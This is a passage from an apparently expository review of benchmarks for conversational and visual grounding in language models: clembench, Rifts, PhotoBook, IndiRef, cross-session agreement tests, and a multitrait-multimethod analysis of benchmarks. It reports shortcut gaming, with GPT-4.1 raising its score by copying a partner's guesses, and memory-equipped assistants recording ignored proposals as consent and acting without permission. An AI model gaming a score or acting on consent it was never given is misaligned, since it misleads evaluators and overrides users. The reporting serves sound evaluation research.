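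Claude used that same description in 72.5% of its 40 episodes and was right 82.5% of the time. GPT-4 produced 29 different descriptions but was right only 75% of the time. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

Such poor descriptions could have worked because of how the designers made the grids. They created the two wrong grids by emptying cells of the target, so the target always had the most filled cells. A guesser could win every episode by picking the fullest grid and ignoring the description. Nobody has shown that Claude did this, but the score doesn't rule it out. A tester could check by giving the guesser a description from a different episode. If the guesser still picked the target, the description did not guide its choice.

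The game is also very short, and the guesser can't ask what the describer meant, so the game doesn't test whether the players can repair a misunderstanding. Both roles share one score, so a loss doesn't show which role went wrong. A model that gave a perfect description would still lose if it misunderstood that description as the guesser.

### Private/Shared

The game Private/Shared comes closer to conversational grounding. In one version, the model plays a customer who wants to book a trip, and its prompt gives five details, such as the destination and the class of travel. A scripted travel agent asks for them one at a time. Before the first question and after each answer, the game master privately asks the model whether the agent knows each detail. The model should answer yes only for the details it has already told the agent.

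This makes six rounds of five private questions, and "no" is correct for exactly half of the 30. A model that always says no would be right 50% of the time, so the designers use Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the model that always says no, κ is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0. The quality score is the harmonic mean of κ and the share of details the model gave the agent correctly. GPT-4 gave every detail correctly in the travel version and had an average κ of 0.82, so its quality score was about 90.

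Chalamalasetti and colleagues say the game tests the agent model and how it is updated through conversational grounding. But the scripted agent never mishears or forgets anything, so it knows every detail in the transcript. A language model could answer every question by searching the transcript, using only a discourse model. The designers could make an agent model more necessary by adding a bad phone line or a second travel agent who joins halfway through.

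A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. It has to begin its answers to the travel agent with "ANSWER:" and its answers to the game master with "ASIDE:", and most aborted episodes were aborted because a model used the wrong label. In the restaurant version, the answer key misspelled "zucchini" as "zucchinni", so a model that spelled the word correctly got no credit.

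### Results from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, GPT-4 had the highest clemscore, 59.48, and the best open model, Vicuna, had only 4.24. GPT-4 completed every episode of the ordinary version of Wordle, in which a player guesses a five-letter word from feedback on each letter, but its quality score was just 3.67. In the 47 explanations for its guesses that the researchers examined, GPT-4 misreported the feedback in only 4%, but drew a wrong or incomplete conclusion from it in another 70%. When the game master also gave a clue to the word's meaning, the quality score rose to 49.67.

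By 2025, version 2.0 had 14 text games with 817 instances, plus a separate set of games with images. Schlangen and colleagues compared models with people who had played four of the original games. The people completed every episode, with an average quality of 86.93. They averaged 72 on Wordle and 100 on the reference game. The best model on the leaderboard, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 82.23 on the same four games.

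*Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* uses transcripts from releases up to version 3.0. In August 2026, Hakimov and colleagues tested nine models on 14 games in 30 languages, with 400 episodes per model in nearly every language. The table below gives some of their English results. The 2023 averages are calculated from the results for each game.

| Model | Year of test | Completed | Quality | clemscore |
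|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2023 | 44.5% | 35.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 85.9% | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 96.1% | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 2026 | 53.4% | 40.1 | 21.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2026 | 75.1% | 67.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2026 | 83.9% | 66.3 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 88.4% | 74.3 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 94.1% | 89.6 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 98.1% | 93.6 | 91.8 |

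The scores from the two years aren't directly comparable, because the games changed. The 2026 study also ran each language only once and had no human players for comparison, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the best models now complete nearly all the English games and play them well, which leaves little room to tell future models apart.

### Answer keys, user votes and games

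Schlangen and colleagues compare game-based evaluation with the two usual methods. Reference-based evaluation checks a model's answers against an answer key. Preference-based evaluation relies on users' votes, as in LM Arena.

| | Reference-based | Preference-based | Game-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the test covers | The tester | The users | The tester |
| Several turns | Rarely | If the user continues | In most games |
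| What counts as success | Matching the answer key | Pleasing the user | Reaching the goal within the rules |
| Can others repeat the test | Yes | No | Largely |
| Main weakness | Answers can leak into training data | No control over content | The activity is artificial |

Games have an advantage when the right reply depends on what has just happened. No answer key could list every good second clue for "ugly", because the best one depends on the guesser's first wrong guess. The game master only has to check whether the guesser eventually says the word. Designers can also generate new instances without writing reference answers, but contamination is still possible. Hakimov and colleagues point out that clembench and its English results are public, so a model may have seen particular words or transcripts.

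Schlangen also thinks games can address the complaint by Raji and colleagues that language benchmarks test world knowledge as well as language, because a designer can control how much a player needs to know. This works for the reference game, where the grids require hardly any factual knowledge, but much less well for Taboo.

A dialogue game is harder to call realistic when a model plays with itself. Two copies of a model have learned the same words from the same text, so a clue that makes sense to one is likely to make sense to the other. The furniture robot can't rely on this, because its partner has a different history. Schlangen considers play with people the most informative kind of test, though it costs more and is harder to repeat.

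### How much of the score is rule-following

The 2023 results depended heavily on whether models followed the rules. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the share of completed episodes nearly doubled, while the quality score rose by only about a fifth. In Taboo, the quality score fell slightly, from 76.47 to 71.95. Most of the rise in clemscore therefore reflected better rule-following rather than growth in situated understanding.

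The best recent models differ more in quality than in rule-following. In English, GPT-5.4 completes about 11% more episodes than GLM-5.2, but its quality is about 26% higher. Rule-following can still change the order of other models. Gemma-4 has slightly higher quality than Qwen3.6 but a lower clemscore, because it completes fewer episodes. GPT-5.4's clemscore falls from 91.8 in English to 74.1 in Romanian, where its quality is still 90.6 but it completes only 81.8% of episodes. In a few combinations of game and language, almost no episodes are completed, which Hakimov and colleagues blame on the way the program reads replies rather than on the models' competence.

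The project describes the clemscore as an indicator of both how well a model follows detailed instructions and how well it simulates goal-directed conversation, so following rules is relevant to the games. But a describer who says "road" has failed at part of Taboo, whereas one who forgets to write "CLUE:" has made a mistake that no human partner would mind. Both mistakes count equally against the percentage of completed episodes. Reporting them separately would be more informative, as would publishing completion and quality alongside any clemscore. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports completion and quality for a small Qwen model with a clemscore of 11.91, which completed 28.57% of episodes at a quality of 41.70.

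### The blocks world and the paper plane

More generally, a simple game may leave out what makes language hard to understand. Terry Winograd's 1972 program SHRDLU followed typed instructions about coloured blocks in a simulated world, and it would count as a player of a dialogue game. It seemed to understand situated language quite well, but in 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland objected that this was only because Winograd's world contained nothing that required real understanding. In his view, the blocks world resembles a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck", so its simplifications are unlike those of physicists, who can ignore friction because its effects are small and well understood.

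Schlangen accepts this as a warning that designers must not simplify away the real challenges. He proposes starting with simple games and removing the restrictions one at a time, for example by adding more varied objects, then letting the environment change, then moving from typing to speech. A model that handles each change has shown it can do more than the previous game required.

This is a reasonable plan for finding out where a model fails, but it doesn't fully answer Haugeland. Everyday conversation may be difficult largely because everything happens at once and nobody says in advance which facts will matter. A model could handle speech in one game and moving objects in another and still fail when a person holding a screw changes their mind halfway through a sentence. The ranking also covers only the options its author thought of, so a designer could reach the top of it and still leave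 out something important.

Schlangen's approach has also progressed unevenly. The clembench games now include negotiation, images and many languages, but the players still take turns and are almost always copies of one model. A high clemscore therefore gives little evidence of how well a model handles interruptions, gestures or partners with a different background.

Haugeland's objection has less force against today's models in one respect. Winograd wrote SHRDLU for the blocks world, and it worked nowhere else. Developers train general language models on text about almost everything, so success in a small game is less likely to depend on abilities that exist only for that game. This difference shrinks when developers train a model on the games themselves.

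## Tests of grounding in conversation and in visual scenes

A score in clembench's reference game shows whether the players picked the right grid but gives very little evidence of how they came to understand each other. Researchers looking for more direct evidence of grounding have measured quite different things.

Each part of the following example corresponds to an indicator that testers use. Two colleagues are sorting photographs over the phone. One says "the one with the dog", and the other asks "the big dog?" By the third round, they both just say "big dog". When one mentions "the one next to it", the other finds the right picture. They sort everything correctly, and a week later they still follow their agreement to throw away the blurry ones.

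| Indicator | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding acts | How often a speaker clarifies, acknowledges or repairs | Whether the act was needed and whether it worked |
| Joint success | Whether the pair reaches the goal | Lucky guesses, shortcuts and wasted effort |
| Change over rounds | Whether the pair settles on shorter descriptions | Understanding between partners who keep using long descriptions |
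| Reference in a scene | Whether the listener finds the right object | Whether the listener would notice a misunderstanding and ask |
| Later use | Whether a partner can use what was said or agreed | Whether a failure began in the conversation or in memory |

### Counting clarifications and acknowledgements

*Conversational Grounding* (2024) lists seven grounding acts from David Traum's research. They include acknowledging what a partner said, repairing an earlier utterance, asking for a repair, and dropping a point without grounding it.

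Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted clarification questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. A clarification question checks what the partner meant, while a follow-up asks for more information. One way to tell them apart is to put "OK" in front, which sounds natural before a follow-up ("Are you happy about the new position?") but odd before a clarification question ("Do you mean the new position?").

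Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In emotional support, 10.8% of its messages were follow-ups, compared with 27.9% for people, and it never asked for clarification, which people did in 3.1% of messages. They concluded that the models they tested tended to presume common ground instead of building it.

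They also measured how far the model and the human used the same act at the same turn, because a count doesn't show whether a question came at the right moment. For follow-ups in emotional support, agreement was only 0.12 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. When they told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, its share of follow-ups rose to 42.3%, well above the human rate. Agreement rose to 0.26 for follow-ups but barely changed for acknowledgements, and for clarifications it fell slightly below chance. However, two people agreed at only 0.36 on follow-ups, so a missing question at a particular turn isn't clearly a mistake.

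Training seems to explain part of the gap. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model to produce answers that raters prefer, and its agreement with people fell as training continued. In the training data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. This makes sense if each rating covers a single reply, because the benefit of a question comes only in the next turn.

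### Who the model is compared with

These results come from 2023 models writing one message at a time in someone else's conversation. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real people using OpenAI's models, taken from Bing Chat and the WildChat collection. It compared them with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

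They report that models were a third as likely as humans to clarify and a sixteenth as likely to ask a follow-up. But the humans in this comparison are the models' own users, who have a different role. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, which is also the rate for the human assistants in MultiWOZ. The requests in the two settings differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but these figures don't show that a model clarifies less than a person would in its place. The result for follow-ups is stronger, because users asked about 16 times as many as the models did but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

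The two studies also reached opposite results on acknowledgements. GPT-3.5 produced too few in the 2023 study, while the models in the chat logs produced too many. But the earlier study counted a message only if its sole purpose was to acknowledge, while the later one also counted replies that repeat part of the request, such as "I can help you write a story". Neither kind of acknowledgement proves that the model understood the request.

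A third measure favours the models even more. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared language models playing patients with people playing patients. It used text encoders, programs that turn text into numbers, to measure how closely each reply was related to what the clinician had just said. With one encoder, the people scored 0.841 and the models all scored between 0.874 and 0.902. A patient who misunderstood the question but echoed it would probably still score well.

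Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Each request calls for the model to ask a follow-up, ask for clarification or just answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, had an average accuracy of 23%, compared with 33% for random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of those that did.

The answer key is open to dispute, however, because it depends on what a separate model predicted the user would do next. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as calling for a clarifying question, though a list of common causes seems a reasonable reply. A low score shows that a model answers before asking for clarification, which is a problem only when the answer is likely to be wrong or useless.

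### A shared task with photographs

In the game PhotoBook, two players each see several photographs and exchange messages to find out which ones they have in common. The same photographs come back in later rounds, so a tester can see whether the players' descriptions change. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) used the game to test three vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. Each model played 50 three-round games with a copy of itself. The table compares the models with human pairs, and its last column shows how far the models' dialogues as a whole differed from human ones.

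| Players | Score (of 18) | Words per game | Turns per game | Distance from human dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 63% |

People sent many short messages and needed far fewer words by the third round, while the models described each picture at length. People also introduced fewer new words from one round to the next than the models did.

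Among the three models, higher task scores did not go with more human-like grounding. GPT-4.1 scored highest, but its dialogues were much less like human ones than GPT-4o-mini's. Claude scored lowest, although it came closest to people in settling on a vocabulary. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and people did best on both measures, so task success and human-like grounding may still be correlated in a larger group.

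Part of GPT-4.1's success was also spurious. The models often revealed their guesses during the conversation and then adjusted them to match their partner's. In 56 of the 150 rounds, both players happened to have the same correct answers, so copying worked. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more in those rounds than in the others, while for people the difference was less than 0.1. Over a three-round game, this adds about

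3 × (56 / 150) × 1.10 ≈ 1.2 points.

Without them, GPT-4.1 would have scored about 13.8, close to GPT-4o-mini's score, which copying had also raised. When Imai and colleagues told GPT-4.1 not to share its guesses, the difference shrank to 0.26. The gap between success and human-likeness was therefore partly due to a flaw in how the game measured success.

They also used a program to rate how well each description matched its picture. These ratings didn't predict success. People's descriptions had the lowest ratings, because people left out details that their partner already knew.

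### Asking for what is missing

A player who fails at PhotoBook may have misread a picture or failed to ask about it. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tried to separate these problems by controlling how much the listener knew at the start. The listener had to pick out the images that a partner had in mind. The study used four sets of images: one of dogs, two of baskets and one of tangrams (abstract figures). GPT-5.4 played the partner, using descriptions that people had given each other in earlier experiments.

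In the first condition, the listener gets a full description and can't ask questions. In the second, it can also ask questions. In the third, it starts with only one uninformative detail. In the last, it gets no description and has to ask questions that the partner answers with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions | One detail, questions | Questions only |
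|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

These models are much newer than those in the earlier studies, and all eight asked more questions when they had less information. Seven of the eight did better with a full description if they could also ask questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 7 points of the human players overall and matched them on one of the basket sets. The 2023 finding that models simply presume common ground is therefore too strong for these models, at least when the instructions invite questions.

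Still, every model did worst when it had to get all its information by asking. A single score would hide how GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ. Gemini led by almost 22 points when the models got a full description and asked no questions, but GPT-5.5 led by 3 when they could only ask questions. Gemini seems better at matching descriptions to images, while GPT-5.5's score drops less when it has to find out what to look for.

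It is unclear how serious the weakness is, because no people played under the same four conditions. Identifying one basket among 18 through yes-or-no questions might be hard for anyone. The models also rarely revised their choices. They made 49 revisions in the main experiment, 26 of which corrected a wrong answer.

### Finding "it" in a room

People in the same room often point or say "that one" instead of fully describing an object. *MM-Conv* (Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues, 2026) contains 6.7 hours of recorded conversation between pairs of people in virtual apartments, including their speech, movements and gaze. Almost half of the main speakers' 4,211 referring expressions were pronouns such as "it" or "those".

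For part of this collection, the researchers gave models a still image from the speaker's viewpoint, the utterance and some of the preceding conversation, and asked them to draw a box around the right object. Online volunteers saw the same kind of material and clicked on the object. The table gives the percentage correct for people, for Qwen2.5-VL (the best single model with this context) and for a two-stage method.

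| Expression | People | Qwen2.5-VL | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, such as "the black sofa in the corner" | 62.5% | 53.2% | 61.1% |
| Partial, such as "the yellowish one" | 61.0% | 29.6% | 49.5% |
| Pronoun, such as "it" | 55.4% | 30.4% | 56.7% |

In the two-stage method, Qwen2.5-VL reads the conversation without the image and replaces "it" with a description, for example "the wall painting". GroundingDINO, a program that finds objects but can't follow a conversation, then searches the image for the painting. The improvement from 30.4% to 56.7% suggests that Qwen2.5-VL could often work out what "it" meant and that GroundingDINO could often find the object. A single model's low score on pronouns may therefore reflect trouble combining the two steps.

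The last row doesn't show that the method matched people. A person's click counted as correct if it landed anywhere in the box around the object, while a model's box had to overlap closely with the correct one. The volunteers were also onlookers who saw only one image. The original listeners could watch and ask questions, so they presumably did better.

Even without the earlier conversation, the volunteers identified 37% of the objects the pronouns referred to, probably because they could see the speaker's hand pointing. Models often picked the hand itself instead of the object. A tester who looked only at the words would miss this failure of multimodal grounding.

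### Using what was said earlier

Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, treat later use of information as better evidence of common ground than acknowledgement, because a listener who says "uh-huh" may not be able to use the information ten minutes later. Their benchmark, IndiRef, has 400 questions about existing dialogues. Some of the dialogues come from MeetUp, the game where two players have to reach the same room, and others come from a game where two people compare slightly different pictures.

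The questions identify things by their place, order or properties. One question might be about the colour of the sofa "in the second house that I visited". Replacing "I" with "you" can change the answer, so the model has to remember who saw what. Some questions are about information that a player implied but did not state. For example, a player who asks whether their partner's bathroom has a pink towel implies that they saw such a bathroom themselves.

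Five open models with up to 32 billion parameters read the full transcripts. Their best score on any type of question was 58%, while people got 87.5% right in a check of the benchmark. Worked examples and clearer instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38% to 60% on questions about order in MeetUp, and from 20% to 42% on implied information, so the way the researchers presented the task explains at least part of the low scores. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

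The models tested on IndiRef didn't have to establish common ground, because two people had already done so. The test is close to the one in the small network described earlier that used transcripts to measure memory for discourse. It would support a claim about conversational grounding only if models that do well on it also handle misunderstandings well in their own conversations.

### Agreements kept across sessions

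Remembering what somebody said is different from remembering what both sides agreed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this distinction in AI assistants that remember past conversations. In one of their 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting the user. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without replying. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

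Chen and colleagues gave credit only when an assistant responded correctly to both versions in a pair, so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero. They tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, with six memory arrangements. The share of pairs with both answers right ranged from 0 to 0.23, while tossing a coin would give 0.25 if acting and asking were the only options.

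Good memory did not prevent these mistakes. With a memory system called MemOS, Qwen scored 0.75 on an existing test of whether assistants keep track of updated facts, but only 0.11 on this one. Giving the models the entire history didn't help much either. But DeepSeek-Flash, with reasoning switched on, could usually act on an agreement when the researchers stated which proposals the user had accepted. It scored 0.73 with that information, compared with 0.07 when it saw only the proposals.

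Two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, made the problem worse when they wrote to memory. Of the ignored proposals they stored, they recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. This is a newer way of presuming common ground, and it can lead an assistant to act without permission.

The test goes beyond grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense, though, because the assistant must also recognise consent. A user who ignores an offer may have understood it. It is then common ground that the offer was made, but nobody has agreed to it. An assistant could therefore be excellent at checking mutual understanding and still be bad at recognising consent. The scoring also counts it as an error when an assistant asks the user to confirm something they did accept, though this mistake would often be harmless.

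### How many benchmarks score grounding

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) studied alignment, meaning whether AI systems behave as people intend. They audited 16 benchmarks for eight properties, including grounding. Two trained coders rated each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 for grounding. A benchmark got 2 only if it scored grounding behaviour itself, such as clarifying a reference or repairing a misunderstanding. It got 1 if a model only had to use information from earlier turns.

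Of the 16 benchmarks, only Rifts and Common Ground, a puzzle that two partners solve together, scored 2. Four scored 1, including MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and the other ten scored 0. Even Rifts and Common Ground measure different things, because Rifts scores only the model's first reply, while Common Ground assesses the partners throughout the puzzle.

The auditors chose well-known benchmarks along with a few interactive ones, so two in 16 isn't an estimate for the whole field. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the two that passed. Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different selection. Of the 34 multi-turn benchmarks they reviewed, six tested grounding within a conversation and none tested it across sessions.

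### One construct or several

The evidence so far suggests that grounding is several abilities rather than one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap ranks when questions replace descriptions. MemOS keeps facts up to date but doesn't help an assistant tell an accepted proposal from an ignored one. GroundingDINO can find a painting but can't work out that "it" means the painting. A reasonable provisional list of separate abilities would be matching words to things, getting missing information, remembering the conversation and recognising agreement.

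None of these studies gave the same large group of models all five kinds of test. Wang and Rambow's table comes closest. Across its eight models, accuracy with a full description and no questions correlates at 0.99 with accuracy when questions are allowed, and at 0.82 with accuracy from questions alone. The second correlation is lower, as expected if asking questions is partly a separate ability. But with only eight models, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97. All the conditions also end with the model picking an image, so skill at matching text to images would raise every score.

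To settle the matter, testers would have to measure at least two indicators in at least two formats. They could score how well a model times its clarifying questions, and how far it settles on shared descriptions over repeated rounds, each in a text-only game and in a game with pictures. If both indicators measure one ability, then, allowing for noise in the tests,

r(questions in text, descriptions in pictures) ≈ r(questions in text, questions in pictures).

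If they measure two abilities, the correlation on the right should be clearly higher. Values of 0.65 and 0.70 would favour one ability, while 0.20 and 0.70 would favour two. If questions in text instead correlate most strongly with descriptions in text, that would suggest a method effect, in which scores agree because the tests share a format. Testers could make the same comparison for agreement-keeping and memory, and would again need an unrelated test, such as arithmetic, for comparison.

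This analysis shouldn't use raw counts of grounding acts. Partners make few repairs when they understand each other, but also when they don't notice their misunderstandings. A count could therefore have no correlation with successful grounding even if repair is essential to it. It would be better to score whether each question was needed, as in the blocks test described earlier.

### Succeeding in a different way from people

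Several of these studies treat human behaviour as the standard, which is right for some purposes. A model that plays a patient so that medical students can practise should talk like one, and a tester can reasonably mark it down for being more responsive than patients usually are.

Human-likeness seems to be the wrong requirement for a claim about conversational grounding in general. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is understanding that is good enough for the current purpose, which does not require 74 short turns. Imai and colleagues point out that extra words add almost no burden for a model, whereas people have limited time and attention. A model that describes a photograph in full at the start may leave less to clarify. If its partner reliably understands, the model has achieved the same result as people by a different method, and it would be a mistake to say that it lacks the capability.

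Success alone is too weak a standard, however, because GPT-4.1 gained points by copying its partner's guesses. The game is also easier for a model when its partner is a copy of itself. The tester also needs to know whether the model would notice if something went wrong.

A tester could find out by deliberately causing a misunderstanding, for example by changing "left" to "right" in one of the model's messages before the partner receives it, and seeing whether the pair recovers. The partner should sometimes be a person or a different model. Recovering about as often as people do would be good evidence that the model has the capability, even if it produces few acknowledgements, but scoring well only when every message arrives intact would not.

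Tests of grounding should also count the partner's effort. Exchanging 800 words about a few photographs may be no burden for two copies of GPT-4.1, but it probably would be for a person holding a screw in one hand and a phone in the other. In that setting, a model that can't be brief hasn't grounded well enough, even if its description is entirely correct.

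## Whether test scores correlate as the network predicts

Testers would need to measure grounding in more than one format to find out whether it is one ability or several. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a design for such studies, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The tester measures every construct by every method and puts all the correlations in one table, which helps show whether scores agree because of a shared ability or a shared format.

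### Two constructs in two formats

Suppose a tester measures two constructs, conversational grounding and memory for discourse, with two tests each. One test is a game with a scripted partner, and the other is a multiple-choice quiz about other people's conversations. In the grounding quiz, the model picks the best reply to an unclear instruction. In the memory quiz, it picks what the speakers agreed on earlier. Fifty models take all four tests, which gives six correlations between pairs of tests. The table shows two invented outcomes.

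| Tests compared | What they share | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding game and grounding quiz | Construct | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Memory game and memory quiz | Construct | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Grounding game and memory game | Format | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Grounding quiz and memory quiz | Format | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Grounding game and memory quiz | Neither | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Memory game and grounding quiz | Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |

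Outcome A supports the tests. The two grounding tests agree well even though one is a game and the other a quiz, and so do the two memory tests, which is evidence of convergent validity. Tests of different constructs correlate less, even when they share a format, which is evidence of discriminant validity. The small correlations in the last two rows don't count against the tests, because a network would predict some relation between grounding and memory.

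In outcome B, scores correlate between tests of the same format, games with games and quizzes with quizzes, whatever the tests are supposed to measure. This is a method effect. Perhaps models do well in both games just because they write their messages in the required form. A tester who ran only the games would find a correlation of 0.75 and might take it as strong support for the predicted link between grounding and memory.

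A simple model shows how large the effect is. Let c be the share of the variation in each score that comes from the construct, f the share that comes from the format, and ρ the correlation between the two constructs. If the formats are unrelated to each other and to the constructs, the expected correlations are:

- same construct, different format: c
- different construct, same format: cρ + f
- different construct, different format: cρ

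Subtracting the last line from the one above it gives f. With the averages from the table, f is 0.375 − 0.275 = 0.10 in outcome A and 0.725 − 0.225 = 0.50 in outcome B. The construct's share, c, is about 0.68 in A and 0.28 in B. So about half of the variation in the scores in outcome B comes from the format.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Benchmark makers don't coordinate their designs, so existing benchmarks seldom form a complete matrix. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to the benchmarks available. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 nano and open models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

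They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's makers said it measured. Seventeen covered four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, including bias, refusal of harmful requests, and over-refusal (turning down harmless ones).

To save computing time, the study left out every task with more than one turn, so it didn't test situated language understanding. No model had to repair a misunderstanding or find out which object somebody meant. The final analysis included only two comprehension benchmarks, one in which models answer questions about stories and one in which they sort texts into categories.

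They also dropped eight benchmarks that ranked the models unreliably. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, the rankings disagreed with those from HELM, an earlier large evaluation, because many models hadn't answered in the required format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items had a two-word answer such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

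For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They then compared the correlations for pairs with the same label with those for pairs with different labels.

Scores on benchmarks of the same capability correlated fairly consistently, but scores on benchmarks with the same safety label often didn't. Many correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were near or below zero. The correlations also didn't distinguish the capabilities, except for summarisation. For example, scores on a reasoning benchmark often correlated as strongly with scores on a knowledge benchmark as with scores on another reasoning benchmark. The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

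### One shared ability or two

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even if the models succeed on different kinds of items, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%.

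For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid 20% of the answers and predicted them in two ways, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows the average gain in AUC from using separate abilities. It covers the 37 benchmarks whose items are scored right or wrong.

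| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were easy to tell apart, mixed pairs should show a larger gain than pairs with the same label.

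The result shows that these scores can't support a claim that a model is good at reasoning in particular, but it doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. People with long arms usually have long legs, so a single number for size would predict both lengths quite well. In the same way, one shared ability will fit the answers if the models that know more also reason better. Part of the overlap may come from each model's general strength, which Desai and colleagues did not control for.

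Refusal and over-refusal show that the method can detect a difference. A model that refuses everything does perfectly on harmful requests and terribly on harmless ones, so a tester would predict a negative correlation between the two scores. The correlation was strongly negative, and the gain was the largest of any pairing of concepts. The result is more convincing because both concepts are tested with free responses that another language model judges, and a method effect would tend to make the scores agree.

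The rankings and the individual answers sometimes conflict. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, correlate at 0.57, but the gain from separate abilities is 0.063, about the same as for refusal and over-refusal. A tester with only the overall scores would think these two benchmarks had much more in common.

### The effect of the score format

Bias benchmarks come closest to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several have separate scores for gender and race. If the tests measure gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues instead found that scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly, as in outcome B.

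They then compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, free responses checked against an answer key, and free responses judged by a language model. In a regression on both factors, sharing a format (coefficient 0.275) and sharing a concept (0.138) both helped to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlated, but format was the better predictor. When they reduced format to whether a language model did the judging, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

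These coefficients are hard to interpret because format and concept overlap heavily in this set. A language model scored the answers on all but one of the refusal benchmarks and on none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The two-way version of format is therefore almost the same as a division between refusal and everything else, and the regression has little information to separate the two. The one exception, the multiple-choice part of the safety benchmark SG-Bench, produced rankings more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of other refusal tests. This suggests a method effect, but a single benchmark is weak evidence. A fairer comparison would need several multiple-choice refusal tests and some reasoning tests scored by a language model.

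### A bias test that tracks reasoning

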